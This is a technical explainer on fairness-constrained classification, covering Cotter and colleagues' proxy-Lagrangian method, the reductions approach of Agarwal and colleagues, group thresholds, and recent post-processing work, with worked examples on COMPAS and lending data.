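Training with Lagrange multipliers can be read as a game between two players, each an update rule in the training program. The model player adjusts the network's parameters to lower the error plus the constraint violations, weighted by the multipliers. The multiplier player adjusts the multipliers to raise the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum. In a convex problem, under general conditions, the game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one model and one set of multipliers where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. That model solves the constrained problem.

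A neural network makes the problem non-convex, so a pure equilibrium may not exist. One example is the one-variable problem from Ramirez and colleagues, which is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. If the multiplier starts at 0.9, the model player chooses x = π/2, which breaks the limit by 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the multiplier rises to 1.1, and the model player jumps to x = 0. Since sin(x) is now 0.5 below the limit, the multiplier falls back to 0.9 and the cycle repeats, so the game never reaches the solution at x = π/6.

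Cotter and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of the same failure. Their objective curves downwards in every direction over a rectangle, and three linear constraints restrict the solution to a triangle inside it. For any multipliers, the model player's best choice is a corner of the rectangle, and every corner lies outside the triangle.

An equilibrium exists under general conditions if the players may choose at random. In the one-variable problem, the model player can pick x = 0 and x = π/2 with equal probability while the multiplier stays at 1. The average of sin(x) is then 0.5, which just meets the limit, and neither player can gain by changing. The average of cos(x) is also 0.5, below the 0.87 of the best single value of x. Randomising can therefore beat every deterministic solution, provided that the limit only has to hold on average.

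For a classifier, choosing x at random means choosing a network at random. For each person, the program draws one network from a list and uses its prediction. In Cotter and colleagues' plots of training on COMPAS, the error and the constraint violations oscillated, which suggests that there was no single equilibrium for the network to converge to.

The other difficulty is that the counts have zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based training needs a surrogate. If the surrogate replaces the counts for both players, the game is played under the surrogate constraints, which can differ greatly from the real ones. Suppose half the reoffenders in every group score 3 and half score -3. Recall is 0.5 in every group, so the true left-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00, below the limit of 1.05. If the hinge max(0, 1 + score) replaces the count of positive answers and max(0, 1 - score) replaces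 the count of negative answers, the left-hand side becomes 2 + 2 = 4. (This hinge is half a point higher than the one Goh and colleagues used, so that it never falls below the true count.) A multiplier updated with this figure would keep rising, although recall is equal in every group.

### Two players with different payoffs

Only the model player needs a surrogate, because the multiplier update uses a rate's value, not its gradient. Cotter and colleagues therefore gave the players different payoffs and called the result the proxy-Lagrangian.

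Write v1 to v4 for the true violations of the four caps, each being the left-hand side minus 1.05. A positive v means that the network breaks the cap, and a negative v means that it has room to spare. Write s1 to s4 for the same quantities with surrogates in place of the counts. The surrogates must be upper bounds, so s is never smaller than v. The weights λ0 to λ4 are non-negative and sum to 1. Then:

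- The model player minimises λ0 × error + λ1·s1 + λ2·s2 + λ3·s3 + λ4·s4.
- The multiplier player maximises λ1·v1 + λ2·v2 + λ3·v3 + λ4·v4.

The weight λ0 applies to the error rate, and dividing a cap's weight by λ0 gives that cap's ordinary multiplier. With λ0 = 0.8 and λ1 = 0.2, a point of violation of the first cap adds a quarter as much to the model player's loss as a point of error. Weight on λ0 adds nothing to the multiplier player's payoff. When the network violates a cap, the multiplier player gains by moving weight to that cap, and when the network meets every cap with room to spare, the multiplier player does best to put all the weight on λ0. A large λ0 therefore indicates that the network in that round was feasible, or close to it.

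In the example with scores of 3 and -3, the multiplier player reduces the weight on the caps in response to a violation of -0.05. The surrogate still determines the direction of the network's update, with the constraint weighted according to the true count.

The drawback is that the game is no longer zero-sum. Computer scientists know of no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a game, in games of this kind. Cotter and colleagues proved that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough. To reach it, the two players have to meet different standards of regret.

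### Swap regret and external regret

Regret measures how much better a player could have done in hindsight. External regret compares the player's total payoff with the payoff from making the best single choice in every round. Swap regret compares it with the payoff from applying the best rule for replacing one choice with another, such as moving any weight on the error rate to the men's cap. The model player needs only low external regret, but the multiplier player needs low swap regret.

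An invented game with two rounds and two caps shows why. In each round, the multiplier player puts all its weight on one item:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight goes to | error rate | women's cap |
| Violation of the men's cap | +0.10 | -0.20 |
| Violation of the women's cap | -0.20 | +0.10 |
| Multiplier player's payoff | 0 | 0.10 |

The player's total is 0.10. Choosing the men's cap in both rounds, or the women's cap in both, would have given -0.10, and choosing the error rate in both would have given 0. No fixed choice beats 0.10, so the player has no external regret. But swapping the error rate for the men's cap would have gained another 0.10 in round 1.

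This missed gain matters because the method builds its final classifier by drawing each round's network with a probability proportional to λ0 in that round. Here it would always draw the network from round 1, which exceeds the men's cap by 0.10. Low swap regret would have prevented this, but low external regret did not.

In general, if the multiplier player had moved its weight on the error rate to the cap for group k in every round, its payoff in each round would have grown by λ0 × vk. If swap regret is at most ε, the average of this product over all rounds is also at most ε. Dividing that average by the average of λ0 gives the expected violation of group k's cap in the final mixture, which is therefore at most ε divided by the average of λ0.

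To keep swap regret low on COMPAS, the multiplier player maintains a table of five rows and five columns, one for the error rate and one for each cap. Each column sums to 1 and records where the weight on that item should go. Training runs as follows:

1. Fill the table with fifths.
2. Find the weights λ0 to λ4 that the table leaves unchanged when it redistributes them.
3. Let the model player respond to these weights.
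4. Count the network's decisions and compute the true violations.
5. Multiply the entry in row i and column j by exp(step size × violation i × λj), where the violation for the error row is 0. Rescale each column so that it sums to 1, and return to step 2.

If a network violates the men's cap, the men's row grows in every column that currently has weight, so the men's cap gets more weight in the next round.

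### What the theorem guarantees

Let εθ be the model player's average external regret, ελ the multiplier player's average swap regret, and L the average of λ0 over all the rounds. Cotter and colleagues prove two bounds for the mixture:

- The expected violation of each true constraint is at most ελ / L.
- The expected error is at most the lowest error of any model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, plus (εθ + ελ) / L.

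The bound on violations applies to the real counts, which is the main advance over methods that use surrogates for both players. The bound on error is weaker because it holds only relative to models that satisfy the surrogate constraints. The mixture may have a higher error than the best model that meets the true caps but not the surrogate ones.

This weakness can be severe when a constraint compares groups. For any score, the hinge for a positive answer and the hinge for a negative answer add up to at least 2. Men and women together make up the whole dataset, so for any network, the hinge version of the left-hand side must be at least 2 for one of them. The limit is 1.05, so no network can satisfy the hinge version of the COMPAS constraint, and the bound on error is then uninformative. A recall floor doesn't have this problem, because a network can satisfy its hinge version by giving the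 reoffenders high scores. A surrogate that stops rising at 1 also avoids the problem, but it is not convex.

The theorem also needs a model player with low regret. Cotter and colleagues assume an optimisation oracle, a hypothetical procedure that gets within a fixed distance ρ of the best network for any set of weights. Then εθ equals ρ. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues (2018), another way of training under fairness constraints, also relies on an oracle. Nobody has such a procedure for neural networks, so in practice the model player takes ordinary gradient steps. If the objective and the surrogates are convex, as they are for a linear model with hinges, gradient steps come with a similar guarantee even though the true constraints are not convex. Training the COMPAS network involves neither an oracle nor a convex problem, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but doesn't cover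 the training run. Cotter and colleagues added the oracle assumption to the abstract in the journal article.

Even with an oracle, the bounds are loose. The multiplier player's swap regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds and grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of constraints. For four caps, the formula gives ελ = 0.01 only after about 355,000 rounds, each requiring an oracle call. If L were 0.5, the violation would then be guaranteed to be at most 0.02. All of these bounds are for the training data.

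A simpler version of the method keeps the two different payoffs but uses the ordinary multiplier update, which controls only external regret. Cotter and colleagues tested it without a proof that it works. In *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019) proved that a generalised version of this algorithm, with a third player added to handle nonlinear constraints, comes close to satisfying the true constraints. Their bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds.

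### Shrinking the mixture to a few models

Training produces one network per round, and a mixture of thousands of networks would be impractical to store or check. Cotter and colleagues reduce the mixture with a linear program that chooses a probability for each network. The program minimises the average error while keeping the average violation of each true constraint at most zero (or some small tolerance), with the probabilities adding up to 1.

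Take two networks and one constraint. Network 1 has an error of 0.30 and breaks its limit by 0.04. Network 2 has an error of 0.34 and has 0.02 to spare. Using network 1 with probability 1/3 and network 2 with probability 2/3 gives an average violation of

1/3 × 0.04 - 2/3 × 0.02 = 0

and an average error of 1/3 × 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.34 = 0.327. Network 2 alone would also be feasible, but its error is higher. Any more weight on network 1 would break the limit.

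If we add a network 3 with an error of 0.33 and a violation of 0.01, the linear program gives it no weight, because an equal mixture of the other two has the same violation and an error of only 0.32.

The best mixture never needs more than m + 1 networks, where m is the number of constraints. With T networks, the linear program has T unknown probabilities. If it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where T of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are constraints. The rest, at least T - m - 1 of them, each set a probability to zero, which removes that network from the mixture. For the four caps on COMPAS, five networks are enough.

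The result is at least as good on the training data as the original mixture, because the program could have chosen that mixture. It is often better, because the early networks in a run tend to be poor and the program discards them.

### Seven datasets and twelve optimisers

Cotter and colleagues chose problems that vary in size, type of model and kind of constraint. Three are public benchmarks and four come from Google:

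| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Training examples | Model | Rate constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | whether someone will sign up for a bank product | 31,647 | linear | demographic parity across five age bands |
| Adult | whether someone earns over $50,000 | 34,189 | linear | equal opportunity for four groups |
| COMPAS | whether someone will reoffend | 4,320 | neural network | equal opportunity for four groups |
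| Business Entity | whether two descriptions match one business | 11,560 | neural network | recall floors and an accuracy comparison |
| Thresholding | whether a search result is worth showing | 70,874 | neural network | minimum accuracy on expert-labelled examples |
| Map Intent | whether a query calls for a map | 420,000 | lattice ensemble | accuracy no worse than the old model's, by region |
| Filtering | whether to discard a search result | 1,282,532 | lattice ensemble | limits on lost correct decisions, by region |

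A lattice ensemble is a group of small interpolated look-up tables. A developer can constrain its output to move in only one direction as a chosen feature increases.

The twelve optimisers combine three training methods with four ways of choosing the final classifier. The training methods are using a hinge for both players, the proxy-Lagrangian with swap regret, and its simpler version with external regret. The final classifier is the equally weighted mixture of all the networks from a training run, the shrunken mixture, the last network, or the best single network. The researchers compared all twelve with unconstrained training.

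The most accurate network may violate the constraints, so Cotter and colleagues ranked the candidates both by loss and by worst constraint violation, then chose the one whose worse rank was best. A network ranked fourth in loss and fifth in violation would be chosen over one ranked first and ninth. They used the same rule on the validation data to choose learning rates. The rule ensures that no rejected candidate is better on both measures, but the chosen network may still violate the constraints.

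On some datasets, the constraints could be met with almost no increase in error. On Bank Marketing, unconstrained training gave a test error of 9.37%, and its largest constraint violation was 1.5 points. The best single model from the swap-regret run had an error of 9.32% and met every constraint. The last model from the hinge run also met them, but only by predicting negative for everyone, which makes every group's positive rate zero. Its test error was 11.4%.

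In the Thresholding problem, Cotter and colleagues used a rate constraint to correct for unreliable labels. Google had a large training set with noisy labels and only 1,814 examples that experts had carefully labelled. They trained on the noisy set and required an error of at most 33% on the expert examples. Unconstrained training missed that target by 3.2 points and had an error of 35.4% on the noisy test set. Training on the expert examples alone met the target, but the error on the noisy test set rose to 39.3%. The best single model from the external-regret run met the target with an error of 35.2% on the noisy test set, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy there.

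### Results on COMPAS

The test results for COMPAS vary more. In the table, a violation is the largest amount by which the classifier exceeds any of the four caps, and a negative number means it meets them all.

| Method | Test error | Violation, training | Violation, validation | Violation, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.3109 | 0.1151 | 0.2143 | 0.1082 |
| Hinge, last network | 0.3231 | 0.1275 | 0.1968 | 0.0996 |
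| Hinge, shrunken mixture | 0.3676 | 0 | 0.0395 | 0.0284 |
| Swap regret, shrunken mixture | 0.3174 | 0.0004 | 0.0851 | 0.0111 |
| Swap regret, best network | 0.3125 | 0.0281 | 0.1084 | 0.0356 |
| External regret, shrunken mixture | 0.3146 | 0 | 0.0813 | 0.0147 |
| External regret, best network | 0.3101 | -0.0069 | 0.0797 | -0.0085 |

Without constraints, at least one group's recall on the test data was almost 16 points above the overall recall, exceeding the allowed 5 points of slack by 10.8. The swap-regret mixture reduced this excess to 1.1 points. Its error was 0.65 points higher, which is about eight more mistakes among 1,225 people.

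The hinge results were poor. The last network broke the caps on the training data by more than the unconstrained network did, and made more errors on the test data. Cotter and colleagues doubt that an unlucky choice of settings explains this, because the last network's validation error was also worse. The hinge mixture satisfied the caps on the training data, but its test error rose to 36.8%. Part of the reason for the poor results may be that no network can satisfy the hinge version of a comparison between groups.

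The best network from the external-regret run had the best result overall. It met every cap on the test data and misclassified about one fewer person than the unconstrained network. It is a single deterministic network from the version of the method that had no proof at the time.

The same network met all four caps on the training and test data but missed them by as much as 8 points on the 612 validation records. Every constrained classifier in the table did worse on the validation set than on the test set. Each group's recall depends only on its reoffenders, and the smallest group may have few of them among 612 people. The table gives one figure per method with no margin of error, so it can't support a ranking of methods that are a point or two apart. It does support the finding that every method that gave the multiplier player true counts got much closer to the caps than unconstrained training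 did.

### How much the new method adds

Cotter and colleagues conclude that the question of whether the proxy-Lagrangian works better than the plain hinge "remains inconclusive". On most of the datasets, one method was more accurate on test data and the other came closer to satisfying the constraints.

The evidence on training data is stronger, which matters because training results measure how well an algorithm solves the problem it was given. The shrunken mixture from the external-regret run had a lower training error than the shrunken hinge mixture on six of the seven datasets, and its violation was never larger. Cotter and colleagues count all seven in the preprint, but on Thresholding the hinge mixture had a slightly lower error, 0.3601 against 0.3605. They later describe the benefit of true counts for the multiplier player as their clearest experimental finding, on both training and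 test data, though the tables support this better for training data.

The experiments also gave little reason to prefer the more complicated swap-regret update, although the theory requires it. The external-regret version usually ended with slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher test errors, and swap regret gave clearly better solutions only on Map Intent.

A single network often did as well as a mixture. In the swap-regret runs, the best network always matched or beat the shrunken mixture on at least one of test error and test violation. The last network was worse than the best network on both measures for four of the seven datasets, as one would expect if training oscillates and stops at a bad moment.

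Cotter and colleagues therefore recommend either the shrunken mixture from the swap-regret method or the best single network from the external-regret method. The external-regret method is easier to program, and it uses a hinge to update the network and true counts to update the multipliers. But saving every network that might turn out to be the best can take a lot of storage. They advise against using a hinge for both players, since it is hardly simpler and usually did worse. They also advise setting constraints tighter than the real requirement, because a classifier that just meets a cap in training will often exceed it on new data.

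### Randomised decisions about people

A mixture of networks is awkward to use in court because two defendants with identical records could get different predictions, as could the same defendant if a clerk ran the program twice. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that a random decision may feel less fair even if it improves a fairness statistic. They add that mixtures take more memory and are harder to test and debug. People can also exploit the randomness wherever they can try again. Someone with a 10% chance of the answer they want has about a 90% chance of getting it at least once in 22 attempts.

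In the example of the two networks, the lottery affects only the defendants about whom the networks disagree. If they agree on 90% of defendants, it affects the other 10%. The prediction may have serious consequences for these people, and a judge could not give them any reason for the outcome beyond the draw.

The timing of the draw also matters. If the program draws a network separately for each person, the share of positive predictions in a large group will be close to the average that the constraint controls. If a court instead drew one network and used it for a year, there would be a 1/3 chance of using network 1, which breaks the limit by 0.04. The average over possible draws would still satisfy the constraint, but that would not help the people judged that year.

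In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) studied how closely a deterministic classifier can imitate a random one. They compared several ways of converting a random classifier into a deterministic one and proved limits on how well any conversion can do. The simplest is thresholding, which gives a positive answer whenever the random classifier would do so more than half the time. As with Goh and colleagues' ramp classifier, this can change the rates drastically.

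Hashing preserves the rates better than thresholding. A hash function turns each person's record into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but never changes for that record. The classifier gives a positive answer if the number is below the person's probability of a positive answer under the mixture, so the same record always gets the same answer. In a group where everyone has a 40% chance, about 40% of people get a positive answer, while thresholding would give it to nobody. According to a review that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, the deterministic classifiers in the experiments performed close to the random one and better than the thresholded one.

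Hashing depends on people having different records. If 100 defendants have identical records and each should have a 40% chance of a positive prediction, any deterministic classifier must give a positive prediction to all of them or none, whatever the hash function. The problem is worst with few features or with coarse ones such as age bands.

Hashing also makes the lottery repeatable, but the results are still arbitrary. Two defendants whose records differ by a single day of age can get opposite answers only because their records hash differently. Cotter and colleagues examined this problem in an experiment that sorted people into bins. Using more bins improved the group fairness measures but made similar people less likely to get similar answers. The reviewer was not convinced that group fairness requires this tradeoff.

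## Meeting the same constraints by reweighting examples or moving thresholds

Cotter and colleagues' two-player method trains the classifier with gradient steps, so the model player needs a surrogate. Developers can also meet rate constraints with ordinary training software that doesn't support constraints. They can reweight the examples and retrain until the classifier meets the constraints, or train once without constraints and then give each group its own threshold. For a given multiplier, both methods target the same classifier. Their results differ when the model is too simple, when its probability estimates are inaccurate, or when the lender doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to.

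### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns training under rate constraints into a series of cost-sensitive classification problems, where each example has its own costs for a positive and a negative prediction.

The loan example, with 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, shows where the costs come from. Suppose the lender minimises

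error + λ × (p+(A) - p+(B))

with λ = 0.06. Each mistake adds 1/1000 to the error rate. Each approval in group A adds 1/600 to p+(A), and so 0.06/600 to the objective, which is as much as 0.10 of a mistake. Each approval in group B takes off 0.06/400, or 0.15 of a mistake.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Answer to aim for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.10 | 1 | approve | 0.90 |
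| Group A, would not repay | 1.10 | 0 | reject | 1.10 |
| Group B, would repay | -0.15 | 1 | approve | 1.15 |
| Group B, would not repay | 0.85 | 0 | reject | 0.85 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so the developer can train on the usual labels with these weights. If λ rose above 0.4, the method would relabel group B's non-repayers as "approve".

The multipliers come from a second player, as in the method of Cotter and colleagues. C is a cap on the sum of the multipliers, and ν is the accuracy the developer wants. The algorithm runs as follows:

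1. Give every constraint a running total of zero.
2. Set each constraint's multiplier to C × exp(its total), divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(total) over all constraints.
3. Convert the multipliers into costs and train a classifier on the weighted examples.
4. Mix all the classifiers so far in equal shares, and calculate how much either player could still gain by changing its choice. Stop if the gain is at most ν.
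5. Otherwise, add to each total the step size times the amount by which the newest classifier exceeds that constraint's limit, and return to step 2.

Suppose neither group's approval rate may exceed the other's by more than 0.05, and C is 0.3. Both multipliers start at 0.10 and cancel out, so the first classifier is the unconstrained one. Its gap of 0.20 exceeds one limit by 0.15 and leaves 0.25 to spare on the other. With a step size of 1.6, the totals become 0.24 and -0.40, and the multipliers become about 0.130 and 0.068. Their difference of about 0.06 gives the weights in the table.

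On the training data, the final mixture has an error at most 2ν above that of the best randomised classifier that meets the limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/C. Both bounds use real counts and don't refer to surrogate constraints, unlike Cotter and colleagues' bound on error. On new data, the bounds gain extra terms that typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples, or of the number in each group for the constraints.

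For demographic parity between two groups, setting C = 100 and ν = 0.01 guarantees an excess of about 0.01, but the worst-case bound is 2.6 billion rounds of training. The guarantee also assumes an oracle, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees from a standard software package in their experiments. These programs minimise a smooth loss instead of the count of mistakes, so the method still relies on a surrogate loss in these experiments.

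The mixture is a stochastic classifier. Developers who want a deterministic one can try a grid of multipliers and keep the classifier they prefer. With two groups, the grid has one dimension under demographic parity and two under equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues think would take too much computation to search.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tests its algorithm on Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918), a study of law students' bar exam results (20,649) and a Dutch census (60,420), training on three quarters of each. The experiments use slacks from 0.001 to 0.1, under demographic parity and under equalized odds. The paper compares the algorithm with the threshold method of Hardt, Price and Srebro and with two older methods that reweight or relabel the training data once, before training. In plots of test error against violation,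 the reductions approach matched or beat every other method up to statistical uncertainty. The threshold method removed the disparity almost completely, but sometimes at a higher error. The reweighting method often left a substantial disparity. Almost every method reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rose most in relative terms.

### Group thresholds after training

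In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro adjusted a trained model's output without changing how it was trained, an approach called post-processing. Their classifier needs only a person's score and group to make a decision. The developer needs labelled data showing how scores, groups and outcomes are related to choose the thresholds.

One threshold per group is enough to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalized odds is harder because moving a threshold changes recall and the false positive rate together. If no useful pair of thresholds makes both rates equal across two groups, the classifier has to randomise.

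Suppose the lender has only the yes-or-no decisions from the loan example. Recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both. No adjustment based on those decisions can raise group B's recall without also raising its false positive rate. The best way to equalize both rates is to make group A's decisions worse. For a random third of group A, the lender ignores the classifier and approves 20% by lot. Group A's recall becomes 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.60, and its false positive rate stays at 0.20. The overall error rises from 22% to 28%. Equal opportunity alone raises the error less, to 26.5%. The lender meets it by rejecting, again by lot, a quarter of the group A applicants it would have approved.

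Scores give the lender more room than decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro studied 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for people labelled Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as defaulting after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and 18% of people at that score default. The study therefore assumed a lender for whom a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed loan to a non-defaulter. It compared four policies with the most profitable thresholds for each group:

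| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups, and the policy had to classify every group as inaccurately as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. Hardt, Price and Srebro consider this a useful incentive, because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by collecting better data. The profit figures treat the 2003 sample as the exact population, so they don't account for errors in estimating the thresholds.

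### Where the two routes meet

Reweighting and thresholds solve the same problem. Let η be an applicant's true probability of repaying, and let n, nA and nB be the numbers of applicants overall and in each group. Take the objective from the reductions example, error + λ × (p+(A) - p+(B)). Approving someone in group A adds (1 - η)/n to the expected error and λ/nA to the penalty. Rejecting that person adds η/n to the expected error. The lender should therefore approve when

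(1 - η)/n + λ/nA < η/n

which rearranges to η > 1/2 + λn/(2nA). In group B the penalty has the opposite sign, so the rule is η > 1/2 - λn/(2nB). With n = 1000, nA = 600, nB = 400 and λ = 0.06, the thresholds are 0.55 for group A and 0.425 for group B.

In the cost table, the charge for an approval is 0.10 for group A and -0.15 for group B. Each group's threshold is one half plus half its charge, which gives 0.55 for group A and 0.425 for group B. At the threshold, the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting. For example, rejecting a group A applicant with η = 0.55 adds 0.10 expected mistakes, which raises the error rate by 0.0001. It also narrows the gap by 1/600, which is worth the same amount, 0.06/600 = 0.0001.

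Equal opportunity gives a similar rule. If the penalty is λ times the gap in recall, approving someone in group A adds λη/nA1 to the penalty, where nA1 is the number of repayers in that group. The threshold is then 1/(2 - λn/nA1) in group A and 1/(2 + λn/nB1) in group B. With 300 repayers in group A, 100 in group B and the same λ, the thresholds are 0.556 and 0.385.

The best possible weighted classifier that uses group membership applies exactly these thresholds. The reductions approach has to train a new classifier for every value of λ, whereas a developer with good probability estimates can adjust λ without retraining until the gap meets the limit.

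The derivation also covers applicants whose group the lender doesn't know. Under demographic parity, an applicant equally likely to belong to either group gets the average charge, 0.5 × 0.10 - 0.5 × 0.15 = -0.025, and so a threshold of 0.4875. A classifier trained on the reweighted examples without group membership as an input approximates this average from the other features, so the reductions approach needs group membership only during training.

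### When moving thresholds is not enough

The derivation used the true probabilities, but a real model only estimates them. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that the adjusted classifier's expected loss is at most 2√2·d above the best possible under equalized odds or equal opportunity. Here d is the largest difference, over all thresholds and all combinations of group and label, between the share of people whose estimated probability exceeds the threshold and the share whose true probability does. For d = 0.01, the bound is about 0.028.

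*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the method can fail without good probabilities. In its example, half the people have a positive label, and the classifier sees two yes-or-no inputs, a feature and the person's group. If group membership matches the label 95% of the time and the feature matches it 90% of the time, the most accurate classifier returns the group. Under equalized odds, an adjustment that knows only this answer and the group cannot get the error below 50%. A classifier that returned the feature would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10%.

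The failure depends on discarding the probabilities. In this example, someone in the mostly positive group has a 99% chance of a positive label if the feature is positive and a 68% chance if it is negative. In the other group, the chances are 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 0.7 for the first group and 0.3 for the second would therefore give predictions that match the feature exactly.

But Woodworth and colleagues also showed that training a model to predict probabilities does not always help. If the model may use only one feature, training selects group membership and leaves out the other feature. Moving the model's thresholds then gives a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25, while the best fair model of the same kind has a squared error of at most 0.09. They concluded that developers must account for the constraint during training, and proposed a further correction on fresh data afterwards.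 They constructed these examples, so the results show that the increase in error can be large but not how often it occurs.

### Post-processing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends post-processing to more constraints, to more than two possible answers, and to cases where group membership is unknown.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose each group's operating point, its pair of recall and false positive rate, before choosing any thresholds. Gaps in approval rates, recall and false positive rates are linear in these two rates. Precision is a ratio, but it gives linear conditions once the developer fixes a common precision that the groups should stay close to. The algorithm tries a grid of common values and solves a small linear program for each. It then reaches the chosen points by moving thresholds and, where necessary,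 making some decisions at random, as in the example where the lender ignored the classifier for a third of group A.

Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in approval rate, recall, false positive rate and precision to 0.05 each and averaged the results over 50 runs:

| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACSIncome, before | ACSIncome, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
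| Gap in approval rate | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gap in recall | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap in precision | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

"Approval" here means a positive prediction. ACSIncome is a modern successor to Adult, with five groups in this test. The precision gap averaged slightly more than the limit, but Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as met because the excess is within two standard deviations. Most of the lost accuracy comes from the constraints themselves, since even a hypothetical method that chose its operating points on the test data reached accuracies of only 0.62 and 0.69. Another post-processing method, which aimed only for demographic parity, kept accuracy at 0.67 and 0.78 but had precision gaps of 0.15 and 0.35.

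A different set of limits reduced accuracy even more. Jiang and Dobriban allowed gaps of up to 0.10 in recall, in precision and in the share of rejected people who were truly positive. Accuracy on ACSIncome fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in approval rates, which this version did not limit, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) handles any set of limits that are linear in a randomised classifier's answers, such as demographic parity, equalized odds, a cap on churn and a cap on how often the classifier declines to answer. The classifier gives each possible answer a probability that falls exponentially with its loss, including the penalties from the multipliers. A parameter β controls how sharply the probability falls. In the loan example, setting β = 100 slightly blurs the threshold. A group A applicant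 whose chance of repaying is exactly 0.55 gets a loan half the time, and one whose chance is 0.575 gets it 99.3% of the time.

The blur makes the multipliers easier to find with gradient methods. Once the developer has estimates of the probabilities, the search needs only unlabelled examples. For a yes-or-no decision, the blur adds at most about 0.014 to the guaranteed error at β = 100. Errors in the probability estimates add to the bounds on both the error and the constraint violations.

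A single threshold doesn't work when a classifier chooses among many possible answers. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the best fair classifier for this setting when group membership is unavailable at decision time. The classifier adds a correction to each answer's probability and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model sorts people into four income bands and gives someone a probability of 0.40 for the second band and 0.36 for the third. If the only correction adds 0.05 to the third band, because the person probably belongs to a group that is underrepresented there, the third band's total rises to 0.41 and the classifier returns it instead of the second.

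Zhang and colleagues turned this result into a reductions method, which trains on a reweighted loss, and a post-processing method, which estimates the probabilities and then finds the multipliers. They compared each with other methods of the same type on Adult, ACSIncome, a Brazilian exam dataset and celebrity photographs, and reported better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They left out the original reductions approach because it handles only two classes. When they combined training under the constraint with post-processing on two of the datasets, the results generally fell between those of the two methods alone.

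### A direct comparison

In *FairGBM* (2022), a paper on gradient-boosted trees with fairness constraints, André Cruz and five co-authors wrote that post-processing can be far from optimal because it acts on an already trained model. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this view in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, training 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. They compared five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions approach and FairGBM, with post-processing under equalized odds.

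Cruz and Hardt corrected two faults in earlier comparisons. First, researchers, including Agarwal and colleagues, had usually required exact equality between groups when post-processing but allowed other methods some slack. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds group thresholds for any chosen slack. Second, earlier studies had compared methods built on models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt therefore took every trained model, including the constrained ones, and reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the underlying scores are. They then chose the model with the highest accuracy on validation data and applied post-processing to it at every level of slack.

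On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals. The reductions approach and FairGBM did best among the rival methods, but the main reductions algorithm took about ten times as long to train as an unconstrained model. On three of the five census datasets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, which in one case was the grid version of the reductions approach. Ignoring fairness in training therefore doesn't always give the most accurate scores, even if thresholds are the best way to use them.

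*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark that covers more types of method, also includes a comparison in which moving thresholds outperformed the reductions approach, 78.3 to 72.3, at the same permitted violation. Both methods performed worse on probability scores than on yes-or-no decisions, because neither optimises for scores.

Cruz and Hardt's results apply to tabular data, where gradient-boosted trees probably produce scores close to the true probabilities. They did not test images, text, or Cotter and colleagues' method. They left out the COMPAS dataset because other researchers had found serious measurement problems in it.

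| | Reductions approach | Group thresholds | Post-processing without known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership at decision time | not needed | needed | a model estimates it |
| Number of constraints | the bound on training rounds grows with the logarithm of the number | practical for a few groups | one multiplier for each limit |
| Probability estimates | not needed, but the learner must handle weights well | must be good in every group | must be good for outcomes and for membership |
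| Computing after the first model | many more training runs | a small optimisation | a small optimisation and a model of membership |
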